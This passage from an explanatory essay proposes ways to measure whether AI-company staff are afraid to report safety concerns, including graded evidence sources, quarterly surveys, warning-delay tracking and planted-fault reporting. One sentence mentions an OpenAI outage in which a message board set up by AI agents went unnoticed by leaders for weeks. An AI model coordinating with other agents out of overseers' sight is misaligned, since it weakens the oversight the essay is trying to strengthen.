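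These percentages are invented, but the reasoning leads to roughly these grades:

| Source | Best evidence it could supply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked memo | A leader threatens people who raise concerns | Weak, because it shows a reason for fear but not the fear |
| Review site or forum | Many similar complaints soon after the incident | Weak, because the writers may be few or may not work there |
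| Open letter | Hundreds of current staff sign a statement that they are afraid | Moderate, and stronger if most of the staff sign |
| Resignation statement | A named person describes a warning she withheld, and why | Moderate for her, weak for everyone else |
| Chat messages | Several people tell colleagues that week that they will keep quiet | Moderate |
| Anonymous interviews | People in different teams separately describe warnings they withheld | Moderate |
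| Court records | Sworn testimony and messages show that people stopped reporting problems | Strong for those people, weak for everyone else |
| Embedded evaluator | Confidential interviews with randomly chosen staff, checked against their reports | Strong, if the evaluator can publish them |
| Repeated staff survey | Far fewer people feel safe than before the incident | Strong, if most people reply |

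Two moderately strong sources can be better evidence together than either is alone, but only if they are independent. A resignation statement, an interview and a lawsuit may all come from the same unhappy person.

The claim is also easy to confuse with the belief that speaking up is safe but pointless, which Microsoft's ethics team had reason to hold. Either fear or a sense that it's pointless could lead someone to say nothing next time. A company can reduce fear by protecting people who speak up, but to change the minds of staff who think it's pointless, it has to sometimes do what they ask.

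### A study that companies could run

A better study would need four measurements, none of them very difficult.

The first is a short survey with the same questions every quarter, since nobody knows when the next scandal will come. The questions should cover whether people feel safe raising a concern, whether they think doing so would change anything, and whether they kept a concern to themselves in the past three months. An outside body should collect the answers from both staff and contractors. If 3,000 people each spent five minutes on it, a round would take 250 hours, which a large AI company could easily spare.

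Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, using anonymous codes, because departures could otherwise distort the result. If 60 of a team's 100 members feel safe and 20 of the other 40 leave, the share who feel safe rises from 60% to 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

They should also compare teams close to the failure with teams that weren't. Suppose the share who feel safe falls from 74% to 58% in the teams involved and from 73% to 70% elsewhere. The extra drop of 13 points is a fair estimate of the incident's effect on those teams if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But a company-wide statement affects both groups, so this comparison would miss part of the effect of a chief executive's reaction. Running the survey at several companies would help, because when one had a scandal, the others could serve as a comparison.

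The second measurement is how long the first internal warning about a problem takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the work. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage went at least five weeks without hearing about the first sighting of the agents' message board. A fair average has to include warnings that don't arrive in time, like this one. California law requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it, so some of these records should exist. But the channel is for catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so a worry about a flattering chatbot might not qualify.

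The third is the number of small failures staff report and the share of deliberately planted faults they report. A fall in both suggests that staff have become quieter or less attentive. If they still report the planted faults but fewer real ones, the model has probably improved.

Last, an outsider could check whether the company does what it promised. After each incident, they could list the promised actions with their owners and deadlines, then check them after three months and again after a year. Staff can see whether the company kept its promises, so the list would help explain changes in the survey. If people feel less safe after a company has kept all its promises, the cause is probably something else.

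Even a quarterly survey couldn't separate the effects of events that happen in the same week. In the week that began on September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled a model over safety concerns, and the public learned of ignored warnings and three dismissals. An open question about what had changed people's minds might help.

The harder problem is persuading a company to publish the results. If a survey showed that employees had been afraid to report dangers, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show it to a jury. A company that waited to see its scores before deciding would probably publish only good ones, so it would have to commit to publishing before the first round. The evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI could run the survey if their agreements let them publish company-wide percentages without asking permission.
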